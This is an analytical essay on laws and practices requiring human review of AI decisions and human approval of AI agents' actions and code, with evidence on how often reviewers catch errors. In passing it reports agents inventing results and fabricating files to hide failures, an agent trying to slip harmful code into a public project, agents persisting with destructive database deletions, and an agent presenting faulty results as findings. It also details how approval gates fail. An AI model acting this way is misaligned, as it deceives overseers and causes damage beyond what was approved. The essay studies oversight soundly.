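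Memorandum M-25-21 from the head of the White House budget office, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), set minimum safeguards for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as someone's rights, health or access to benefits. This applies whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the safeguards by having a person sign off, as it might under a ban on "solely" automated decisions. The agency could still argue that the output was only a minor factor.

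The people who operate these systems must have periodic training and assessment specific to the system. Agencies must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, "when appropriate", give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. They can adapt an existing appeals process for this. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone who doesn't get a review can't use it to demand one. It requires agencies to test the AI before deployment, but not to test how well their staff catch its mistakes.

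An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and cannot delegate the decision, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Allowing waivers because of increased risk is sensible, since human review sometimes makes decisions worse and few review clauses allow for that. But a waiver to protect operations doesn't require a finding that review increases risk, so a busy agency could use one to drop a review that works.

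Vought deals separately, in a footnote, with safety mechanisms that must act immediately to prevent harm. Requiring a person to approve each activation would be impractical. If a sensor detects gas in a tunnel, for instance, people could die while the ventilation system waits for a supervisor. The agency must still work out how to oversee the mechanism.

The memorandum excludes national security systems. For weapons, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have explained that this doesn't require a person to control the weapon manually. The judgement can come earlier, in deciding where, when and why to use it. A commander who switches on a ship's missile defences doesn't need to track missiles better than the radar does, but does need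 to know whether airliners use that airspace. If an operator instead has to confirm that each target proposed by a model is a combatant, the safeguard depends on the operator noticing the model's mistakes.

| Rule | What it requires of the person | What remains if the person is less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Presence; regulators add competence and authority, and the SCHUFA ruling looks at effect | The right to be heard and to contest the decision |
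| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, undefined | The same rights |
| EU AI Act | Competence, training and authority | Stopping a system that has visibly broken |
| Canada's directive, higher levels | Presence and authority, with training | Someone who answers for the decision |
| M-25-21 | Training and "suitable" oversight | Appeals that bring in new facts |
| Directive 3000.09 | Judgement at some stage | Responsibility for when and where to use force |

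None of these rules requires an organisation to show that its reviewers improve the decisions. The EDPS sets a higher standard in its 2025 paper, which is not a legal interpretation. It defines oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of the system's decisions, and as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

The EDPS also recommends a "presumption of automation by default". If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions. One of the paper's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to classify suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over who could enter a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the tool. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officers in that position are deferring to the tool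 or would have reached the same view anyway, so it matters who bears the burden of proof.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado has written a similar presumption into its rules. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. An output materially influences a decision only if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. A rejected applicant could rarely prove this, because only the employer knows how the recruiter used the output.

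The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that put the burden of proof on the employer. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter on recruitment. If an employer reviews a system's score, rank or recommendation about a person before or during a decision, that output is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that whoever decided independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer departed from the output also counts.

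In a worked example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has no rebuttal.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two earlier versions of the rule. Both had a further condition, that the presumption applied only if the output was consistent with the final decision. One version treated any more than trivial influence as enough, and let employers respond that the decision maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the output. Under the other, an output could count as minor if independent information had played a significantly larger role. It also mattered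 under that version, as it does under the adopted rules, whether the decision maker understood the subject.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to the October draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw argues that the presumption penalises accuracy, because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger it, and that it would weaken the incentive to have a human review at all.

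The point about accuracy is somewhat persuasive, because a good recruiter and a good tool will often agree, and agreement doesn't show that one influenced the other. The point about incentives is weaker, because the employer needs an independent review for a rebuttal. A different problem with the adopted rules is that an employer could improve its records by having recruiters reject a few high-scoring candidates. Guidance that treats frequent agreement as rubber-stamping creates the same temptation.

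The rules also don't test whether the reviewer chooses well. An employer could show that a manager had the time, authority and expertise to review candidates and did so independently, even if that manager picks worse candidates than the tool would. The statute also excludes tools that people use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A recruiter who reads an AI summary of each CV but never sees a score may therefore not trigger the presumption, even if the summary leaves out a candidate's most relevant job.

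The presumption settles only whether the law applies, not whether the employer discriminated. If the law applies, the employer must send a rejected applicant an explanation within 30 days. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must send a confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45, and Staney notes that AI "may not assist" in that review. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules specify when a company can decline such a request. According to a Colorado General Assembly bill summary, employers must keep compliance records for at least three years.

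A person reviewing without AI may be less accurate than the tool. The applicant has little to lose from a review because the first decision already went against them, but a mistaken reversal could deny another candidate the job. The explanation may be more useful than the review. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires the explanation to describe the roles of the system and any human reviewers, and to disclose any score that was a principal reason for the outcome. In one example, a landlord charges a larger deposit because a system scored the tenant's risk of damaging property at 82 out of 100. A tenant who learns this can point out that the damage on record came from a burst pipe in the flat above.

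The AI company xAI has challenged the law, and Staney reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

### Whether officials override the right cases

Rules that let officials override a system help only if officials override it in the right cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this for bail judges, who saw an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release each defendant before trial and could override it.

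The judges' accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could estimate how the algorithm would have performed if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

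All of these judges were qualified and had full authority, so a rule that requires only competence and authority would treat them alike. The better ones seemed to rely more on relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to dramatic events. A court with 20 judges like these would have about two whose overrides improved its decisions, and it couldn't tell which two without measuring. The study defines a mistake narrowly, in terms of defendants' misconduct before trial. A judge may have other reasons to release a sole parent despite a high risk score, but this measure would count the release as an error.

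The result also depends on the algorithm. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk assessment in only some cases. The assessment did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. So an agency can't assume that its algorithm makes better decisions than its staff because a different algorithm did better than judges in another court.

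Overrides can also be unfair even when they look like ordinary discretion. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright studied Kentucky, where a law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override that default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

People who write anti-discrimination rules often hope that a human will correct a biased system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent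 the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

Guidance would help with priorities, but discrimination is also hard to see in a single case. Suppose a system approves 60 of every 100 male applicants and only 50 of every 100 equally qualified women. At the men's rate, it would have refused 40 of those women instead of 50, and each of the ten extra refusals may look normal. A fair-minded official who reviews the files one at a time could miss the pattern, though an analyst with a spreadsheet would find it in minutes.

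The best evidence that staff can correct a system comes from Allegheny County, whose child-welfare tool scores calls about possible abuse or neglect. A technical fault caused some of the tool's inputs to be miscalculated, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong than when it was right, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

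The staff could draw on what the caller told them and on records about the family, so they did not have to find the mistake by studying the score. This supports the idea that reviewers help most when they have their own information. The fault also caused some errors that a person familiar with the family might notice. Staff might catch fewer errors if a tool's inputs were all correct but it weighed them slightly badly.

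A second study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared four years of staff decisions with what the scores alone would have produced. It found that staff reduced the disparity between the investigation rates for Black and white children from 20 per cent to 9 per cent, partly by assessing the whole situation and adjusting for the tool's known limitations. The effect on accuracy was less clear, so an agency would have to decide how much it values accuracy and how much it values reducing the disparity.

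### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

A government might want a person to decide even if officials never caught an error. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish several jobs that a law might give that person, such as correcting mistakes, accepting responsibility or protecting people's dignity. They ask lawmakers to specify the job because each one requires different powers.

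One reason for these rules is accountability. A court can question an official, an employer can dismiss them, and voters can remove the minister they work for. This accountability doesn't require the official to predict better than the model, or a person to be involved in every case. M-25-21 requires an individual to sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use of AI, so someone is answerable for the system even if it decides thousands of cases by itself. Making a person responsible for each case helps when an applicant wants to know why their claim failed, since the person who approved the system may never have heard of the applicant.

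The right to be heard is much older than AI. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), a case about prisoners who wanted oral hearings, the UK Supreme Court accepted that a fair hearing tends to produce better decisions. It held that hearings also matter because people feel unjustly treated if nobody listens to them, and because a fair procedure shows due respect to those whose rights are at stake. A claimant may also know facts missing from the file, such as a stay in hospital, and an official can act on these without being a better judge than the model in general.

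A language model could record the same facts and reassess the case, perhaps more patiently than a busy official, so a hearing can bring in information without a human decision maker. It is harder to settle whether a machine can show respect by listening. Many people would feel that no one had listened to them, although that feeling may depend partly on custom and could change.

Officials also use discretion to decide when to make an exception to a rule. Suppose a claimant sends in a form three days late because their child was ill. If a model correctly identifies the form as late, a reviewer has no mistake to catch. Someone must still decide whether to excuse the delay, and the law gives that decision to an official who acts on behalf of an elected government. A model could recommend whether to excuse it, and might be more consistent than officials are. Kentucky's bail decisions show why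 consistency matters, since judges used their discretion less favourably for Black defendants. An agency can limit such disparities by requiring officials to record a reason for each exception and comparing the exceptions across groups.

The argument from dignity is the hardest to test. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, those who judge others should also be open to judgment. Unlike a model, a judge who sends someone to prison could one day be put on trial, and so has a reason to take the decision seriously. On this view, a human should decide even if the model is more accurate.

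But the person affected may care more about the result than about having a human decide. A prisoner might spend another year in jail because a parole board made the decision, when a model would have correctly recommended release. The reversal of roles can also be theoretical, because a well-paid judge is unlikely ever to face eviction over unpaid rent. A right to request human review, such as those in the GDPR and Colorado's law, partly answers this objection, because people who are content with the automated decision don't have to use it.

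### Responsibility without control

Accountability is a good reason to involve a person only if that person can affect what happens. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, even if that human had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

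The Uber crash in Tempe is a partial example. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable for the pedestrian's death. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been watching television and was partly to blame, but Uber's managers had designed the job and were much better placed to make staying alert easier.

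The EDPS likewise warns that adding a human should not deflect accountability for a system's decisions. It cites Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020 after the pandemic had closed schools. About 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were disproportionately affected. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so it could not have protected students however expert its members were.

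A worker with formal authority to override a system can be almost as powerless as one without it. The EDPS notes that operators may be reluctant to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Even a capable reviewer is pushed towards agreement, because officials can blame the system for mistakes they make by following it but not for mistaken overrides. An agency that wants its officials to use their authority has to protect those who make a reasonable override that turns out badly, and it should hold the manager who sets the caseload responsible along with the official who signs.

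## Rules that a person must approve an AI agent's actions or code

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. Any step can do damage before the task is finished, so reviewing only the finished result, as an official does when signing a refusal of benefits, may be too late. Companies therefore often add approval gates, which are points during the task at which the agent must wait for a person's permission before it acts.

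Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a website. The gate works like this:

1. The agent chooses its next action, such as deleting a folder of old files.
2. The software that runs the agent holds the action back and shows the developer a request, containing the exact command or a short description of it.
3. The developer allows or refuses the action. Many tools also offer to allow all similar actions from then on.
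4. If the developer agrees, the action runs and the agent plans the next one. If not, the agent looks for another way or stops.

The approver may also be someone other than the person who set the task. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, explains how its customers can build an approval step. The workflow pauses and issues a token that identifies the job. An approval application shows a reviewer the decision to be made, then sends back the token with the reviewer's yes or no. Reviewers know only what the application displays unless they investigate for themselves.

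An approval gate has some value even if the approver is a much worse programmer than the agent. The approver may know that a folder holds the only copy of a client's photographs, and only someone with authority over the company's money can agree to spend it. But the gate can't protect approvers from a command whose danger they don't recognise.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it wrote any file or ran any command. Users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

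Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, but plans are also easier to judge, because users know what they wanted and can reject a technically sound plan for building something else.

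Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were in a study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

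That drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command early on. They had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their employer's systems. Anthropic does not report whether the testers could identify the dangerous command when told to look for one, which would help show whether they approved it through inattention or inability. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

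Many users had already stopped seeing some or all of the requests. By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent had at some point turned approvals off or told Claude to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off. Nearly half of active users had written standing rules to let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python. That is almost the same as allowing everything, since such a program can delete files or send data elsewhere. An employer whose policy requires staff to approve each action should therefore check how staff have set up their tools.

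### The time available for each request

Anthropic estimates that permission requests require "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. A developer who received 200 requests and had an hour to review them could spend 18 seconds on each. If the developer ran three such agents at once, there would be 600 requests and only six seconds for each. Spending a minute on each would take ten hours.

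The developer could divide the hour unevenly. If ten of the 200 requests get four minutes each, the other 190 share the remaining 20 minutes, or about six seconds each. This is sensible provided the developer can tell within six seconds which requests deserve four minutes.

Suppose also that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, or one per five-day week. If the developer answers each day's requests in one long session and performs like Anthropic's testers, they refuse 17 per cent of dangerous commands among the first 50 requests and 5 per cent among the other 150. Overall they catch 8 per cent, or four of the 50 dangerous commands in a working year. Splitting the day into four sessions, with breaks that fully restored their attention, would raise this to eight or nine, but more than 40 would still get through.

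Requiring approval may still be worthwhile, because some commands do enormous harm. Users refuse about 3 per cent of requests, so this developer refuses 30 a week, nearly all of them safe. Catching one dangerous command takes about 375 needless refusals and more than 60 hours of the developer's time. That is well worth it to stop a command that would have erased a company's only record of its orders, but far too much to save a test file the agent could recreate in seconds. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

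### Requests that hide the danger

More time helps only if the request contains enough information to judge the action. If it shows the exact command, the developer has to understand it, and a command to run a script called "clean-up" doesn't reveal what the script will delete. If the request instead describes the action in plain English, the agent requesting permission often wrote the description.

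*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi published in August 2026, cites research in which agents concealed failures by inventing results or fabricating files. An agent can also give a misleading description of its actions without intending to deceive. If it has mistaken the live database for a test copy, it will describe the deletion of that database as clearing out test data, and a developer who relies on the description will make the same mistake.

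The software around the agent can reduce this problem by showing the reviewer information that the agent did not write, such as a database's name and number of records. Someone who knows little about databases can still see that a database with 400,000 customer records is unlikely to be a test copy.

Other dangers appear only when several actions are combined. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a folder for testing. An hour later it adds the test results, then asks to publish the folder so a colleague can see them. Each step is ordinary, but together they put the customers' records on the internet. The developer has to remember the first request to know that the last should be refused, perhaps after answering 40 others. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver must keep track of the agent's goals, plan, current state and earlier actions, and that current interfaces are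 not designed to support this.

Approving a whole plan in advance makes such combinations easier to notice, but an agent may depart from its plan when a step fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Requiring the agent to ask for approval again whenever it departs from the plan would help, as long as departures are rare enough for people to read each request.

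### Reviewing code before a merge

Software companies used a slower kind of approval long before they had agents. The author of a change, whether a person or an agent, works on a separate copy of the code and submits a pull request, which shows the lines the change would add and remove. Automated tests usually run on it. A reviewer reads the change, asks for corrections and eventually approves it for merging into the main version. On GitHub, a widely used platform for sharing code, a company can block a merge until a designated owner of that part of the code approves it.

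Reviewing a pull request suits people better than answering a stream of permission requests. The code stays the same while the reviewer reads it, and the reviewer can run it or question its author. The company can often undo a merge if something goes wrong. But a pull request highlights only what changed. If the agent updated a calculation in one place but not in two others that should match, the reviewer has to know about those two or go looking for them.

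According to the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Amazon introduced additional reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after failures that lost it orders. The explanation of the failures mentions advice that an AI agent "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". A senior engineer who knew the wiki was out of date could have caught this without being a better programmer than the agent. The rule makes most sense for mistakes like this, where the reviewer knows a fact from working at the company that the model doesn't have.

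It is less clear how much review would have helped in another Amazon case. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused outages after engineers let it work with minimal oversight. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", in a statement quoted by the newsletter Last Week in AWS. Both accounts can be true, because poorly set access controls can let an agent act without a second person's approval. But if nobody properly reviewed the changes, the outages don't show whether a reviewer would have recognised the mistake.

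Agents can also write code faster than people can read it. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, five agents that each submit two 300-line changes a day will create ten hours of daily reading. No longer requiring approval for individual actions can make this worse, because agents that work without interruption finish more changes. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their pull requests in the morning. It also says that business users of its automated check ship about 25 per cent more pull requests, though the teams that adopted it may already have been more productive.

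Reviewers with too much to read take shortcuts. The experienced developers in the study that Mitchell and colleagues cite also assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. That is risky when the agent also wrote the tests, because the same misunderstanding can affect both. If the agent applies a discount before tax when it should apply it after, and writes tests that check for the resulting price, the code will pass even though the price is wrong.

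Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, analysed a collection of more than 33,000 pull requests that agents had written for popular GitHub projects, to study how people review the security-related ones and what is associated with rejection. Such records show what reviewers reject, but measuring what they miss also requires knowing which approved changes were faulty.

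### Evidence that people still contribute

In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but that humans remained involved. It also found that AI had not significantly sped up the work as a whole.

Someone who has worked on a change with an agent knows what the change is for, and should review it better than a colleague seeing it for the first time. But working with an agent is different from finding faults in its code, and Google's finding doesn't show how many of the agents' mistakes those people caught.

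Review did work in one case. During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, an AI agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. However, AISI's *Incident Report* says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

The maintainer was in a better position than most people who approve an agent's work, having neither asked for the change nor needed it for a task of their own. A developer who approves their own agent's code wants the feature and may have a deadline. One refusal also can't show how often maintainers catch harmful code, since harmful code they accept might go unnoticed for months. The case does show that people can still sometimes catch a capable agent.

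### Amazon's criticism of repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve or reject an agent's actions start well, but that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day, then gradually stop after weeks of false alarms. The Next Web reported the interview in June 2026.

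Brandwine calls this process "normalization of deviance," in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. This seems a plausible explanation of how people handle approval requests, where a careless click almost always has the same result as a careful one. He argues from experience and analogy, though, and Anthropic's experiment supports only part of his argument. The testers got worse over a session, but they were not doing a good job at the beginning either.

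Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted and for which employee, and that employee remains responsible if the agent causes an outage. This gives employees a reason to think before they deploy an agent and helps investigators afterwards, but it does not stop a harmful action in progress. For that, Amazon relies on limits to what each agent may do.

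Naming a responsible employee can also create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Brandwine described agents that persist with a destructive way of completing a task, such as deleting and recreating a database to upgrade it. An employee who gave the agent permission to delete databases can reasonably be held responsible for the result. If the company set the permissions and the employee only typed "upgrade the database", most of the responsibility belongs to more senior people.

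Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells services for running agents and human approval slows them down, but accepts that the problem is real. Amazon's additional senior reviews suggest that it has not given up on human approval. These reviews are consistent with its argument as long as senior engineers review a modest number of substantial changes. If the number of AI-assisted changes keeps growing, those engineers could end up doing the repetitive job that Brandwine warns about.

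### Remedies for approval fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues think that companies can make approval work better, but that most current designs suit the agent's way of working and neglect what the approver needs. They collect remedies from research on automation, psychology and interface design, and sort them into six groups. Each has a limitation when a company applies it to agents:

| Group | Example | Limitation |
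|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Too slow for hundreds of requests |
| Decision design | The user reviews a batch of related changes together | The changes must be reversible until then |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants errors and tracks time spent on each review | Staff may work to the measure |
| Training and exercises | Staff learn which errors to expect and practise without AI | Takes time away from other work |
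| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Rest doesn't reveal an error that a fresh reviewer can't see |
| Role design | The approver gains nothing from approving and has no output target | An outsider may know less about the task |

The second group looks the most promising for the developer with 200 requests a day. If the software let routine actions through and grouped the rest into ten decisions, an hour of review would allow six minutes for each. The developer could also see related actions side by side, which would help with dangers that arise from a combination of actions. Somebody would still have to decide which actions count as routine, and if they misclassified a dangerous one, no person would see it.

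Behavioural monitoring can show whether the other remedies are working, but some of its measures are ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with the agent less over time, as a possible sign that they have stopped thinking, but disagreement should also fall if the agent improves. Planted errors are more informative because the employer knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge people's performance.

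The paper recommends using several remedies together but does not test them on people overseeing agents. It also mentions early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, so a company that adds useful friction to its agent may lose customers to one that doesn't.

One objection the paper considers is that people will adapt to agents, much as they learned how far to trust search engines. Its reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise, often partway through a running plan. This difference will make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The evidence that overseeing agents does lasting harm to people's abilities is also weaker than the paper's title suggests, since it relies partly on developers' own accounts and on studies of other uses of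 AI.

The most original concern Mitchell and colleagues raise is how approvals are used afterwards. AI developers often train models on human feedback, and may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next round of approvals even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured it in a working product. They propose checking approvals against independent measures of oversight quality before training on them. A company could do this by having a second engineer examine a random sample of approved actions, with the full logs and no deadline.

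## Which clauses fail first as models improve

A review clause has failed as a safeguard when reviewers catch too few of the model's mistakes to justify the time they spend and the right answers they change to wrong ones. Some clauses have already failed by this standard, and others may never fail. Nobody seems to have tracked the same clauses across several generations of models, so the order in which they fail can only be inferred from separate experiments, many of them on models that are now old.

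Six things should affect how early a clause fails:

1. how far the model already outperforms the reviewer at the task
2. how cheap a check is compared with doing the work
3. how soon errors show themselves
4. how much time the reviewer has for each case
5. whether the reviewer has information that the model lacks
6. whether someone can undo the action

An easy check, or a fact that settles the question, can keep a clause working however far ahead the model is. For example, a clerk can still catch an invented citation by looking it up. Without either, the clause depends on the reviewer's judgement and fails soon after the model's judgement becomes better. A shortage of time can make it fail earlier, while the reviewer is still the better judge. Early feedback doesn't help a reviewer catch the current error, but it lets them learn, and the organisation can correct the error if the action can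 be undone.

### Whether models already out-reason reviewers

On some tasks, models are well ahead of most specialists. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It also beat a human baseline for efficiency on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a player works out unfamiliar environments. Few mathematicians could check the FrontierMath answers by solving the problems themselves. In medicine, even GPT-4, a much older model, outscored physicians at diagnosis in a 2024 trial.

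Most jobs involve more than answering exam questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on work its own staff do. In the October test, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

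The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the write-up might have found this interesting and missed the faulty setup, which a researcher would have seen in the logs.

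In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of ability. A general ranking is therefore a poor guide to how much checking a model needs in a particular job.

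Epoch's test is good evidence that specialists can still out-reason models at much of their own work, but it probably overstates the specialists' lead. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. A test that drops tasks once models master them will always make models appear to fail everything. Epoch's graders also had a list of criteria for each task, which an ordinary reviewer rarely has.

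Google researchers tested much easier work in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

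Much of that drop occurs because one wrong answer in 16 fails the whole group. The drop still matters because reviewers tend to trust a model that has handled similar cases well. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted whether a model would fail its variants. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had just one troublesome question. A reviewer who finds a mistake therefore learns little about where to look for the next one.

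The 86 per cent doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual people got 91 per cent of the original questions right, even after the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three in four people solved. Nobody tested people for consistency, but someone with an independent 91 per cent chance on each of four variants, and one try at each, would get all four right only about 68 per cent of the time. The researchers also kept only questions that some model had failed, so the test exaggerates how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

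People and models struggled with different tasks. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest skills. Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. A reviewer is therefore more likely to catch a misread photograph than a flaw in a long argument, but most of the clauses described so far concern text.

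Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, "which makes it harder to describe" them. This is a little overstated, since the model passed only 74 per cent of the question groups on Google's strict measure. But leading models were noticeably more consistent on text than on images, so obvious mistakes seem to be disappearing first from the kind of work that office staff review.

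### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

A task is verifiable if a computer can score the result, for instance by timing a program or checking a proof. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. An agent can improve its score on a verifiable task by trying something, measuring the result and trying again. It can't use that method to decide which question is worth asking or what evidence would answer it.

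Their main evidence comes from an experiment that all three helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each. The agent also had $3,000 of model use and the computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

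The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. It had tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. AI reviewers raised many of the same problems during the work, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results.

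Two papers are a small sample, newer models have replaced both models tested, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work. Owen (2026) also reached an early answer of "No" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on a separate Epoch test.

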